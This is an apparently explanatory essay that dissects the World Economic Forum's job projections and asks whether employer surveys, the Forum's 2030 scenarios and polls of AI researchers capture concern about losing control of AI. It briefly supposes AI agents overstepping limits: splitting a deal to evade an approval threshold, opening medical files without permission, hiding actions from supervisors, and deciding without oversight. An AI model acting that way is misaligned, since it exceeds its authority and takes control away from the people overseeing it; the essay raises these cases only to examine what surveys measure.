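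- jobs created: 20 × 10% ÷ 100 = 2%
- jobs lost: 50 × 20% ÷ 100 = 10%
- net change: 2% − 10% = −8%

The Forum also publishes "churn", which is jobs created plus jobs lost as a share of the original workforce, or 12% in this example. Churn doesn't include people who change jobs for personal reasons. If there were 20 million accountants worldwide, the rates would mean 0.4 million jobs created and 2 million lost, a net loss of 1.6 million.

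The actual formula also uses the share of the workforce that respondents assigned to each group. These are shares rather than numbers of people, and the Forum doesn't describe adjusting them for company size, so a company with 600 employees could influence a role's growth rate as much as one with 600,000.

Readers can calculate the Forum's starting employment figures from some published results. Proto Thema's *WEF*, a Greek news article about the 2027 edition, reports that nursing is projected to grow by 8 million jobs, or 33%, so the Forum must have started from about 24 million nurses (8 ÷ 0.33).

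### Whose jobs the totals cover

The World Economic Forum bases the number of people in each occupation on estimates from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The ILO's data covered 2.18 billion employees in 2025 but had no breakdown by occupation for China. The Forum filled the gap by assuming China has the same mix of occupations as the rest of the world, which raised the total to 2.76 billion.

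About 580 million of those employees, or 21%, are therefore in China, and the Forum inferred their occupations from other countries. If they make up the same share of the final result, about 16 million of the 78 million net new jobs depend on this inference. Chinese companies did answer the survey, so the Forum had to infer how many people do each job in China but not what employers there expect.

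The Forum had enough survey answers to estimate growth only for roles that employ 1.18 billion people. It left out the other 1.58 billion, more than half of the total. The published percentages match the smaller number:

- jobs created: 170 million ÷ 1,180 million = 14.4%
- jobs lost: 92 million ÷ 1,180 million = 7.8%
- net gain: 78 million ÷ 1,180 million = 6.6%

The Forum rounds these figures to 14%, 8% and 7%, which is why the reported net gain is 7% even though 14 minus 8 is 6.

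The World Economic Forum describes these as percentages of "today's total employment", which is misleading. As a share of all 2.76 billion employees, the net gain is only 2.8%. The totals don't cover the jobs of the other 1.58 billion, which might increase or decrease. If those jobs fell by 5%, the loss of 79 million would cancel the entire net gain.

The Forum counts only employees, so its calculation excludes people who work for themselves, such as a farmer who works her own land or a man who sells phone cards from a stall. The Forum chose employees because the companies in its survey employ people formally. However, the ILO's category of employees also includes many people who work for an employer without a contract or social insurance, so it doesn't exactly match the workforce of the surveyed companies.

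The Forum says that the future of small companies is outside the scope of the report, but it doesn't describe removing their staff from the ILO's numbers. Suppose supermarket chains expect self-service tills to replace a fifth of their cashiers. The Forum would apply that rate to cashiers in general, including those in village shops. The rate could be too high for shops with a single till, which can't replace only a fraction of their one cashier. It could also be too low for small shops if the cheaper chains drive some of them out of business.

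### How much of the change comes from AI?

The Forum calls lost jobs "displaced", a term it uses more broadly than most writers on AI do. Its 92 million displaced jobs include every job that employers expect to lose because of five trends: technology, the green transition, demography, economic uncertainty and the fragmentation of the world economy. Jobs that a factory cuts because demand has fallen count towards the total, even if the factory has not automated any work.

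According to the World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2025), employers expected technology to both create and remove more jobs by 2030 than any other factor. They generally expected the green transition and demographic change to add jobs, and economic uncertainty to remove them. They expected geopolitical tensions to have a smaller effect.

The 2025 edition attributed 11 million new jobs and 9 million lost jobs to AI and information processing technologies, a net gain of 2 million out of the total net gain of 78 million. The total therefore mostly reflects other causes and is poor evidence that AI creates more jobs than it destroys.

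AI accounts for a larger share of job changes in the 2027 edition, although its net effect is even closer to zero. Schneeweiss (2026) notes in *AI to create 19 million jobs, displace 18 million globally by 2032* that no other single cause changes so many jobs. The World Economic Forum puts the net gain at 0.4 million, not the 1 million the title implies, because the title's figures are rounded. AI's share of all jobs created and lost rose from about 8% in the 2025 edition (20 million out of 262 million) to about 11% in the 2027 edition (37 million out of 345 million).

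The Forum's net figures for other causes in the 2027 edition are much larger:

| Cause | Net change by 2032 |
|---|---|
| All technology trends together | +23 million |
| AI | +0.4 million |
| Robots and related technologies | nearly +2 million |
| Growing working-age populations | +11.2 million |
| Climate and energy trends | +10.1 million |
| All causes | +89 million |

The technology total includes the figures for AI and robots. Proto Thema reports that cybersecurity and digital infrastructure drive much of the growth in that group.

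Only 24% of employers named growing working-age populations as an important trend, yet it has the largest net effect on jobs of any trend. The Forum calls these effects "modelled". A trend that few employers mention can still have a large effect if it applies to very common jobs. For example, 5% growth in an occupation with 200 million workers adds 10 million jobs, while 50% growth in one with 2 million adds only 1 million.

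Respondents can't separate the causes cleanly. Suppose a bank plans to close branches because customers prefer its app, rents have risen and a chatbot now answers most questions. The head of personnel knows how many cashiers will go, but she has to guess how many would have stayed without the chatbot. For ten of the 15 occupations that shrink most in the 2027 edition, including accountants and data-entry clerks, employers attributed about a third of the losses to generative AI. That share may be a reasonable summary of many such guesses, but it is an estimate rather than a measurement.

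A net figure near zero also shows little about how workers are affected. Employers expect 11 million fewer cashiers and 12 million more agricultural workers by 2032. These changes would nearly cancel out in the total, but few city cashiers could take a farm job. The Forum reports that 44% of the roles most similar to a declining role are also declining. It also says that out of every 100 workers worldwide, 64 will need training by 2032 and 14 will probably not get it.

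### What the 86% means

The 2025 edition also reports that 86% of employers expected AI and information processing technologies to transform their business by 2030. This is the share of companies that gave that answer, or roughly 900 out of 1,043 if all of them answered the question. It includes companies that plan to hire because of AI, to dismiss people, or to keep the same staff and give them different software.

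The category is also broader than AI, and no minimum amount of change is set for "transform". A law firm that expects software to draft all its contracts and a hotel chain that expects better booking forecasts could both say their business will be transformed. The 86% therefore can't be used to calculate how many jobs AI will change. It also doesn't conflict with AI's small share of the job totals, because nearly every company can expect AI to matter while few expect it to change how many people they employ.

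In the 2027 edition, 60% of respondents expected AI to affect their organisation's growth by 2032. The earlier figure was for transformation of the business, so the difference between the two doesn't mean that interest in AI has fallen. A company could expect AI to transform its work without expecting to grow faster. AI was the trend employers mentioned most often in 2026.

### Five editions compared

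The Forum's projections have changed a great deal from one edition to the next:

| Edition | Period | Jobs created | Jobs lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |
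| 2027 | 2027–2032 | 217 million | 128 million | +89 million |

The first two rows measure something different from the others. In 2018 and 2020, the Forum estimated how many jobs would appear or disappear as work shifted between people and machines. From 2023, it included every large trend that employers expected to affect their workforce. The fall from +58 million to −14 million therefore doesn't show growing pessimism about technology.

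The last three editions are more alike, but they cover very different numbers of workers. Clarion India's *14 Million Jobs Worldwide will Vanish in Next 5 Years*, a reprint of a CNN story, puts the 2023 edition's net job loss at 2% of employment. Catacora (2024), in *WEF Expects 23% of Jobs Will Change by 2027 Because of AI*, gives the total churn as 23%. That churn was 152 million jobs (69 million created plus 83 million lost), so the base must have been about 660 million employees (152 million ÷ 0.23). The base was 1.18 billion in the 2025 edition and, according to Proto Thema, 1.48 billion in the 2027 edition.

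Dividing each total by its base gives rates that readers can compare more fairly:

| Edition | Employees covered | Created | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 660 million | 10% | 13% | −2% |
| 2025 | 1.18 billion | 14.4% | 7.8% | +6.6% |
| 2027 | 1.48 billion | 14.7% | 8.6% | +6.0% |

The net gain rose from 78 million jobs to 89 million between the last two editions, but the rate of gain fell slightly. At the 2025 edition's rate, the larger base would have produced a gain of about 98 million. Employers were therefore a little less optimistic in 2026 than in 2024, despite the higher headline number.

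### Why did the net loss become a net gain?

Employers expected similar job churn in the 2023 and 2025 editions, at 23% and 22%. In 2023 they expected to cut more jobs than they created, but in 2025 they expected to create almost twice as many as they cut.

The state of the economy probably explains part of this. The 2023 edition appeared after a year of high inflation and rising interest rates, and Clarion India attributed the expected disruption to a weakening economy as well as to technologies such as AI. By the summer of 2024, when companies answered the next survey, inflation had slowed in many countries. A personnel director who has just frozen hiring is likely to predict fewer jobs than one who has just started hiring again, even when asked about the next five years. Inflation seems to have influenced responses to the Global Risks survey in a similar way.

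The 2025 calculation also covers more occupations. Adding occupations can turn a net loss into a net gain if the added ones are growing, but not if they are shrinking at the same rate as the rest. If the original 660 million employees still faced a net loss of 14 million jobs, the other 520 million would need a net gain of 92 million, or about 18%, to produce the 2025 result.

The 2025 edition projected that the number of farmworkers, already more than 200 million, would grow by about 35 million by 2030, which is nearly half of the net gain in jobs. Without them, the total would still have been positive, at around 43 million, so farmworkers alone don't explain the change from a net loss to a net gain. But an estimate for one very large occupation, from the kind of company that employs few of the world's farmworkers, can move the global total by more than all the effects that the Forum attributes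 to AI.

AI accounts for very little of the change. The total moved by 92 million jobs from one edition to the next, while AI's net effect in the 2025 edition was a gain of 2 million.

### Have the projections come true?

The totals are difficult to check against later employment. Statisticians count how many people have jobs, but not how many jobs technology or demography has created, so no official figure corresponds to the 170 million or the 92 million. The net change is easier to test, but only with the same occupations, countries and assumption about China as the report.

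Large shocks can also outweigh the changes that a forecast like this predicts. Employers surveyed for the 2018 edition couldn't have foreseen the pandemic that began within two years. The ILO estimated that the working hours lost in 2020 were equivalent to 255 million full-time jobs, more than four times the net gain that the Forum had projected for 2018 to 2022. Most of those hours later returned. The Forum could fairly reply that it was predicting lasting changes in the kinds of work people do, which a temporary shutdown doesn't disprove. But this reply makes the projection harder to refute, since a critic would first have to separate the lasting changes from the temporary ones.

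The projections for single occupations are a better test. If the Forum is right about nurses, the 24 million in its 2026 base should become about 32 million by 2032. Anyone with the ILO's data could check this, as long as the ILO doesn't change how it classifies nurses. The 2023 edition's projections can be tested this way once data for 2027 are available, and the 2025 edition's in 2030.

The 2025 edition and the one published two years later both cover 2027 to 2030, so their projections can be compared. In the 2025 edition, robots were the largest net cause of job losses, at about 5 million. In the later edition, employers expected robots and related technologies to add nearly 2 million jobs. The projected gain in farm work fell from about 35 million jobs to 12 million, though the two editions may define the occupation slightly differently. The two sets of projections are unlikely to both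 be right for the years they share.

Employers should change their plans when they learn something new, but such revisions suggest that the uncertainty is much larger than a figure like 78 million implies. The Forum publishes its totals without a margin of error. A conventional margin would cover only the chance involved in picking companies at random, which isn't how the Forum found them. It would miss the larger uncertainties, such as the mix of jobs in China and the 1.58 billion employees for whom there is no estimate.

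### Can employers predict employment?

The best argument for asking employers is that they have good information about some things, such as their own plans. A bank's head of personnel may already know which branches will close next year, and nobody outside the bank can know this better. Her prediction may even help bring about the result, since she will help carry out the cuts. The argument is strongest for large companies' near-term plans.

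It is weaker for the world as a whole, because companies' plans can conflict. Suppose three supermarket chains serve the same city, and each plans to hire 10% more staff because it expects to take customers from the other two. The survey would record growth of 10%. But the city's residents won't buy 10% more food, so at least one chain will probably hire fewer people than it planned, and total employment may not grow at all.

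The survey also can't include companies that don't exist yet. A business founded next year might employ thousands of people by 2030, or put thousands of people elsewhere out of work. Established companies can guess at the effect on their own staff but have no reason to report the new company's hiring. These omissions could make the Forum's net figure either too high or too low.

Executives who answered in the summer of 2024 also had to predict what AI would be able to do in 2030, and few people in personnel departments have special insight into that. The number of jobs that employers expect AI to create or remove has nearly doubled since then. Proto Thema says this fits the view of the Nobel Prize-winning economist Philippe Aghion, who argues that AI speeds up both the creation and the destruction of jobs, but that the evidence on AI's effect on employment is still mixed. Employers' expectations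 can't settle that question, because executives read the same news as everyone else, so an expectation that many of them share may come from a single source.

The World Economic Forum acknowledges several of these limits. It introduces its totals with the words "extrapolating from the predictions shared by Future of Jobs Survey respondents, on current trends". It publishes estimates for a role only if it has enough answers, and it says which kinds of work the report doesn't cover. Headlines rarely include these caveats. Even the Forum's press release for the *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) has "78 Million New Job Opportunities by 2030" in its title, which makes a projection for less than half of the world's employees sound like a forecast for everyone.

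Between the two latest editions, the Forum also published *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, which presents scenarios instead of a single number. Drawing on the views of chief strategy officers and other experts, it describes how the labour market might look in 2030 under different assumptions about progress in AI and the availability of skilled workers. A government can't use these scenarios to work out how many cashiers to retrain, but they are useful because employers can't predict how AI will progress.

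The survey is most useful for planning where it relies least on extrapolation. If most large retailers expect to employ fewer cashiers, a training college has good reason to offer fewer courses for them, whatever happens in China or on farms. The global totals depend on several further assumptions. In the 2025 edition, AI's job gains exceed its losses by two million, a margin far too small to show whether AI will create or destroy jobs overall. If employers overestimated the new jobs by a tenth and underestimated the losses by a tenth, correcting both errors would give 10 million of each.

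## Can a survey of employers show anything about control of AI?

Companies decide how much of their work to hand to AI systems, so a survey of employers could in principle show whether they worry about keeping those systems under control. The 2025 Future of Jobs Report covers AI at length, but its chapters on jobs and workforce strategies don't discuss any survey answers about AI failing, acting without authorization or being impossible to supervise.

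### Where AI appears in the survey

| AI as | Employers' answers in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| A technology that changes the business | 86% expected AI and information processing to transform theirs by 2030 |
| A cause of job changes | 11 million jobs created and 9 million lost by 2030 |
| An occupation | AI and machine learning specialists are among the fastest-growing roles |
| A skill | "AI and big data" is the fastest-growing skill |
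| A reason to retrain or move staff | 77% planned to train staff to work with AI, and 47% to move people out of roles that AI disrupts |
| A reason to hire | 69% planned to recruit people who can design and improve AI tools, and 62% people who can work with AI |
| A reason to cut staff | 41% expected to employ fewer people as AI becomes able to do their jobs |
| A business opportunity | 49% expected to reorient their business towards AI |

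The World Economic Forum's survey seems to reflect real differences in how much companies expect to use AI, because the answers vary between companies in a plausible way. In financial services, 97% of companies expected AI to transform their business, compared with 72% in energy technology and utilities. Among companies with over 50,000 employees, 6% expected to be little exposed to AI, compared with 16% of those with fewer than 1,000.

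It is harder to check whether the survey could pick up worries about control, because the World Economic Forum's account of its method describes the questionnaire's five parts but doesn't reproduce the questions. One part covers automation and companies' approach to "enabling people and technology working together". A question about supervising AI would fit there, but neither chapter includes results from one.

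Employers also named the main obstacles to changing their business. The two most related to control of AI were regulatory concerns, which 39% chose, and a lack of adequate data and technical infrastructure, which 32% chose. A bank might pick either because it has postponed using an AI agent whose decisions nobody can trace, but it might also do so because it is waiting for a ruling on data protection or has old servers.

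The Forum supplements these answers with a question from the Executive Opinion Survey (EOS) about barriers to adopting AI. Half of the executives chose a lack of skills and 43% chose a lack of vision among managers. The other barriers the Forum discusses are cost, poor fit with local business needs, complex regulation and limited consumer demand. An executive who thinks AI agents are too unpredictable to use would struggle to express that by choosing any of these barriers.

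In its 2024 Executive Opinion Survey, the World Economic Forum also asked executives what AI will do, and it has published all eight possible answers. The most popular was that AI will displace a large number of jobs (54%), followed by higher profit margins (45%). Only 12% expected higher wages. The answer closest to describing a malfunction was that AI will worsen discrimination against particular groups (21%), because a company could cause this without meaning to. None of the eight is about AI systems disobeying or misleading the people who use them.

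Employers had one small opportunity to raise control of AI in the main survey. When they listed small but strategically important roles that would grow, they could write in one role of their own, such as "supervisor of AI agents". But the Forum then assigned these written answers to its standard list of occupations where it could, so it might have counted that supervisor among the AI and machine learning specialists, alongside people who build the agents.

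### The assumption behind the questions

In all these questions, AI is something that employers use. A company chooses which tasks to automate, buys software to do them, and retrains or dismisses the staff. In the conclusions to the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum says that a "core tenet" of the report since it began is that leaders' policy, business and investment decisions will determine the future of work.

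This is a reasonable way to think about most automation. Cashiers lose their jobs because managers order self-service tills, and the tills play no part in that decision. The tenet is also meant to encourage leaders to act, and few people would object to that.

A survey of employers works less well when an AI system doesn't do what its owner decided. Suppose a haulage company lets an AI agent sign contracts worth up to $50,000 without approval, and the agent splits a $200,000 deal into four $50,000 contracts to close it quickly. In the Forum's survey, the company would count only as having automated its purchasing. Its answer would be the same whether managers found out the next day and switched the agent off, or found out two years later, when no employee knew how to do the purchasing.

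### Does a labour survey need to cover this?

The Forum could reply that a survey about jobs doesn't need to cover catastrophes. Personnel directors know about hiring plans and wages, but most know no more than other people about whether an AI system might escape human control. No one expects employers to forecast the number of nurses after a nuclear war either. The Forum also covers global risks in a separate report.

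This is convincing for the worst outcomes, because a wrong estimate of the number of accountants would hardly matter if AI caused a disaster that killed a large part of humanity.

But the reply doesn't cover more ordinary failures, because the job totals depend on whether AI is reliable enough to be given the work. An insurer with 1,000 claims handlers might plan to employ only 600 by 2030, with an AI agent doing the rest of the work. If the agent approves false claims or opens medical files it has no permission to read, the insurer may keep all 1,000 and even hire more people to check the agent's decisions.

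Even a moderate number of such cases would change the published figures. If AI proved too unreliable for a third of the work employers planned to give it, employers would cut 6 million jobs because of AI instead of 9 million. With hiring unchanged, AI's net gain would rise from 2 million jobs to 5 million.

Some employers probably allowed for this. But a personnel director who predicted few job cuts because she doubts that AI agents will be reliable gave the same answer as one who finds them too expensive. By the test set out earlier, the job figures therefore don't measure concern about control.

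The World Economic Forum already asks employers about some subjects well beyond personnel management. It asked how "increased geopolitical division and conflicts" would affect jobs, and employers expected more work for security specialists. The reliability of AI also affects whom companies hire and dismiss, so it belongs in a labour survey too.

### Who does the tasks?

One measure in the Future of Jobs Report could be indirect evidence about control. In its country profiles, the World Economic Forum gives the percentage of tasks completed by "predominantly people, predominantly technology, or a combination of both". The global figures for 2025 were 47% for people, 22% for technology and 30% for a combination.

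Employers expected that by 2030 about a third of tasks would be done mainly by people, a third mainly by technology, and a third by the two together. The share done mainly by people would fall by nearly 15 percentage points. The Forum attributes 82% of this fall (about 12 points) to automation and 19% (about 3 points) to more collaboration between people and machines. The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding.

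"Technology" here means machines and algorithms of every kind, including ticket barriers and payroll software from the 1990s, so the 22% isn't the share of work that AI does. The figures are also executives' estimates. Few companies count their tasks, and it isn't obvious whether answering a customer's letter is one task or several.

The Forum points out that these are shares, not amounts of work. If a company does 100 tasks today, people do 47 of them mainly on their own. If it does 200 in 2030 and people's share is 33%, they will do 66. The Forum concludes that any concern about people running out of things to do "would be misplaced". That goes too far, because the shares are also compatible with people doing less. If the company still does 100 tasks in 2030, people will do 33 of them mainly on their own.

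Employers in insurance and telecommunications expected more than 95% of the fall in people's share to come from automation, while those in healthcare and government expected nearly half to come from collaboration. This is mildly reassuring about the public sector, where a loss of human influence would be especially serious.

In four industries, including financial services and electronics, the figure for automation is over 100%. This can happen if the share of tasks that people do alone falls by 10 points and the share they do with machines falls by 2. Technology's share then rises by 12 points, which is 120% of the fall in people's share. Employers in these industries expected machines to take over some of the work that people and machines now do together, as well as some that people do alone. A bank might stop having staff review loan applications that its software has scored.

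### What a rising machine share would show

The argument for gradual disempowerment starts from the idea that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. If the share of tasks done by machines rose in every edition of the report, that would be some evidence that large companies needed people less. If the share stayed at 22% for the next 20 years, the argument would look weaker. The figure is worth tracking, even though the Forum didn't design it to test this argument.

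The Forum comes close to the argument when it asks how far workers will share in prosperity if more of a company's output and income comes from "advanced machines and proprietary algorithms". That question is about income, though, and people could keep their income while losing their influence.

A rising machine share of work would still be weak evidence that people are losing control, because machines have taken over much work without taking over decisions. Tractors and combine harvesters do most of the heavy work on a modern farm, and the farmer still decides what to plant. People can also keep a lot of power with a small share of the work if their tasks are essential. A few hundred air traffic controllers can close a country's airspace by going on strike, no matter how much of the work computers do.

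The main difficulty is that the number of tasks done by people or machines doesn't show who has authority. In a warehouse, people may carry every box while software determines where they walk, when they take breaks and whose contract to end. In a hospital laboratory, machines may carry out nearly all the tests while a doctor decides which tests to run and can stop them at any time. People do a larger share of the tasks in the warehouse but have far more control in the laboratory.

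Tasks also differ in importance. Approving a $10 million loan is one task, and so is printing the letter that tells the customer. If a bank gave the approval to software and the printing back to a clerk, its task shares would stay the same, although a significant decision had moved from a person to a machine.

The shared category of work done with technology also includes both a clerk who reads every file before accepting the software's recommendation and one who accepts every recommendation without reading the files. A company whose staff slowly moved from careful checking to automatic approval could therefore report the same 30% every time, even though someone worried about gradual disempowerment would want to detect that change.

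To learn about authority, the Forum would have to ask about decisions instead of tasks. It would need to ask employers who can overrule the software, how often anyone does, and whether the company could operate for a week without it.

### The Forum's scenarios for 2030

Control of AI does appear in *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, the scenario paper the World Economic Forum published in January 2026. Mark Elsner of the Global Risks Report's core team was among the contributors.

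The scenarios combine two uncertainties, AI advancement and workforce readiness. AI advancement is how far and how fast AI improves in capability and autonomy, and it can be "exponential" or "incremental". Workforce readiness is how many workers have the skills for an economy that relies on AI, and it can be widespread or limited.

| Scenario | AI advancement | Workforce readiness | What the Forum writes about control |
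|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | Workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees", but weakening control over AI agents is among the top risks |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Limited | Some businesses leave decisions entirely to AI agents, with little or no human oversight |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Widespread | People keep the decision-making roles, but relying too much on AI weakens their judgement |
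| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Limited | Slower progress leaves time for countries to agree on rules before AI is widely used |

The Age of Displacement comes closest of the four scenarios to describing uncontrolled AI, though none is about that. In this scenario, technology does more than half of all tasks by 2030, compared with the third that employers expected in the survey, and nearly 90% in the most exposed industries. Companies can't find enough skilled people, so they let AI agents make decisions unsupervised. Some governments try to limit the use of AI, but competition makes the limits "economically and politically untenable". Many governments struggle to maintain democratic oversight when autonomous systems make key decisions.

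These passages narrowly meet the earlier test for a written chapter, because they describe decisions passing to AI systems in a way that people can't easily undo. They also conflict with the "core tenet" of the Future of Jobs Report, because leaders can't simply choose a better outcome if competition makes restrictions untenable. However, the same scenario gives a handful of "state-like companies" unchecked influence over the world economy and control over access to AI. People run those companies, so people still hold much of the power.

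The choice of uncertainties affects how control appears in the paper. Very capable AI counts as exponential advancement whether or not people can control it. Oversight fails in The Age of Displacement largely because too few workers have the right skills, which makes training look like the solution. Training would help managers who don't understand their company's software, but it might not help if an AI agent deliberately hid its actions from well-trained supervisors. That could happen in Supercharged Progress too.

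The Forum had a practical reason to stop at two uncertainties. Adding a third, such as whether people can control advanced AI, would have doubled the number of scenarios to eight, too many for most executives to use. The Forum could have replaced workforce readiness with control of AI, but then the paper would no longer have been about talent.

The Forum also lists eight indicators that would move differently in each scenario, including unemployment, productivity growth and consumer confidence. One is the share of businesses scaling up AI agents, which starts at 23%. None measures whether those businesses can supervise their agents, so a reader could follow all eight until 2030 without learning whether control was weakening.

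### How the Global Risks Report uses the job figures

The Forum's job projections also appear in the 2026 Global Risks Report, where "AI at large" includes two estimates of how AI could affect employment. In the more optimistic one, the Forum writes that the effect on the labour market will be "positive on balance", citing 92 million lost jobs and a net gain of 78 million.

Those totals cover every trend in the employers' survey, not only AI, so a reader of the Global Risks Report could easily overestimate the number of jobs employers expect AI to remove by a factor of ten, and the net number they expect it to add by a factor of 39. The Forum was more careful in its scenario paper, published the same month, and attributed the new and lost jobs to "global macrotrends".

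The pessimistic estimate is that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The Forum took it from a May 2025 column on the news site Axios, which reported a warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The Forum doesn't name him in the text. His company builds AI systems, so he knows more than most personnel directors about what they may soon be able to do. But he was describing what could happen, and he hadn't surveyed the companies that would make the cuts.

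Both estimates could be true, although the Forum presents them as opposing views. If unemployment in the United States rose from about 4% to 10%, roughly 10 million more people would be out of work. The employers' projection includes 35 million additional farmworkers, more than three times as many, and the world could still gain 78 million jobs.

With the correct figures for AI, the two estimates conflict. Employers expected AI to remove 9 million jobs worldwide by 2030, while Amodei's warning implies the loss of at least that many in one country. The Forum quoted larger numbers, which made the disagreement look much smaller.

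Both estimates assume that AI does the work well enough for companies to dismiss people. If companies found they couldn't supervise AI agents closely enough to trust them with a junior analyst's work, fewer people would lose their jobs than either estimate suggests. But if they handed over the work anyway, job losses could match the forecasts whether or not anyone could still control the agents.

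## What do surveys that ask directly about loss of control find, and could the Forum ask the same?

Neither of the Forum's surveys has a question about loss of control, but several other surveys do. The longest-running one is by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest results, which came out in September 2026, although the researchers answered in December 2024.

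### AI researchers

The main question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the median answer as 10% and the mean as 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

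The wording comes close to the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because people who have permanently lost their power can't get control back. But it also covers extinction by other means, such as a virus that terrorists design with AI, so the 10% figure combines loss of control with the worst forms of misuse.

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The low response rate matters if worried researchers are more likely to reply. For example, if the people who replied put the probability at 18% on average and the rest would have said 5%, the average for everyone invited would be 0.10 × 18 + 0.90 × 5 = 6.3%. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this objection to the previous round, but also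 credited the team with trying to limit the problem. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the six venues.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for that previous round, in 2023. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median then doubled in a little over a year, while the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% in 2024. If another two in every hundred had answered 5%, the median would have been below 10%.

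### Forecasters and the public

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, described in Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at about 0.4%.

The institute also asks about smaller catastrophes. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes a question from late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Deaths are easier to count than losses of control, which makes it easier for the institute to score its forecasters later. But this measure would include a pandemic that terrorists made with AI and exclude gradual disempowerment in which nobody died.

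Pollsters have asked the public about control more directly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports on a Yahoo News survey that YouGov ran in October 2025 with 1,770 American adults. 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. So at least 10% of respondents thought people were likely to lose control of AI but didn't think it was likely to destroy humanity, and a survey that asked only about extinction would not have identified this group.

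In September 2026, Public First asked 2,064 American adults a similar question for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The poll ran just after AI company employees publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, which may have raised the figures. It also isn't clear what a "moderate" risk means here, since someone who thinks the probability is 2% could reasonably call that moderate or significant.

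In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the question covered extinction before 2050 or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave probabilities of 60–80%. Some respondents thought the risk was low, and others said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

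### Surveys that rate AI harms separately

AI Impacts also asks researchers how much concern particular scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. In 2023, AI Impacts listed eleven scenarios, and at least a third of researchers thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio gives the shares for the 2024 round:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
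| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, authoritarian governments control their populations, or inequality grows | 69–72% each |
| A powerful AI system has badly set goals | 46% |

Even among AI researchers, far more people worry about misinformation than about a system with the wrong goals. If the Forum's respondents have similar priorities, a high score for the AI item probably reflects concern about deepfakes more than concern about loss of control.

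A smaller survey had similar results. The technology site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 to name the main danger of the next ten years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% chose misuse and 28.2% chose structural effects, such as economic upheaval and the concentration of power. Both ranked above AI systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend. Yet more than 40% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

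The most detailed attempt to separate AI harms was run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In late 2025, soon after the Forum's latest survey closed, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each rated only the risks within their expertise.

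For each risk, the experts divided 100% between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Unlike the Forum's 1-to-7 scale, this method separates likelihood from severity.

The experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from AI misalignment (systems acting against people's goals) at about 17% if organisations and governments took no extra precautions, and at 9% if they took practical, affordable ones. For false information, the probability without extra precautions was 12.8%. Misalignment therefore ranked above false information, the reverse of the order in the AI Impacts survey. The two rankings are compatible if researchers think misinformation is nearly certain to do some harm but misalignment is more likely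 to do enormous harm, a difference that a question about "concern" can hide.

### Why the results don't convert into Forum scores

Comparing the researchers' median of 10% with the AI item's ten-year score of 5.28 can't show which group is more worried. The Forum surveyed mostly business people and academics from many fields, while AI Impacts surveyed people who publish research on AI. The main AI Impacts question also has no deadline, so a researcher who expects people to lose control in 2080 could answer 60% and still give the AI item a 2 for the next ten years.

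The units differ too, and a probability of extinction can't be converted into a severity score, because the score also depends on how the respondent views every other harm from AI.

Different groups can give very different answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event on AI existential risk at Harvard. They answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about the risk than most, although small changes to the question may also have contributed.

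### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by giving different researchers different versions of its extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the survey's methods, and the results for 2023 were as follows:

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
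| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
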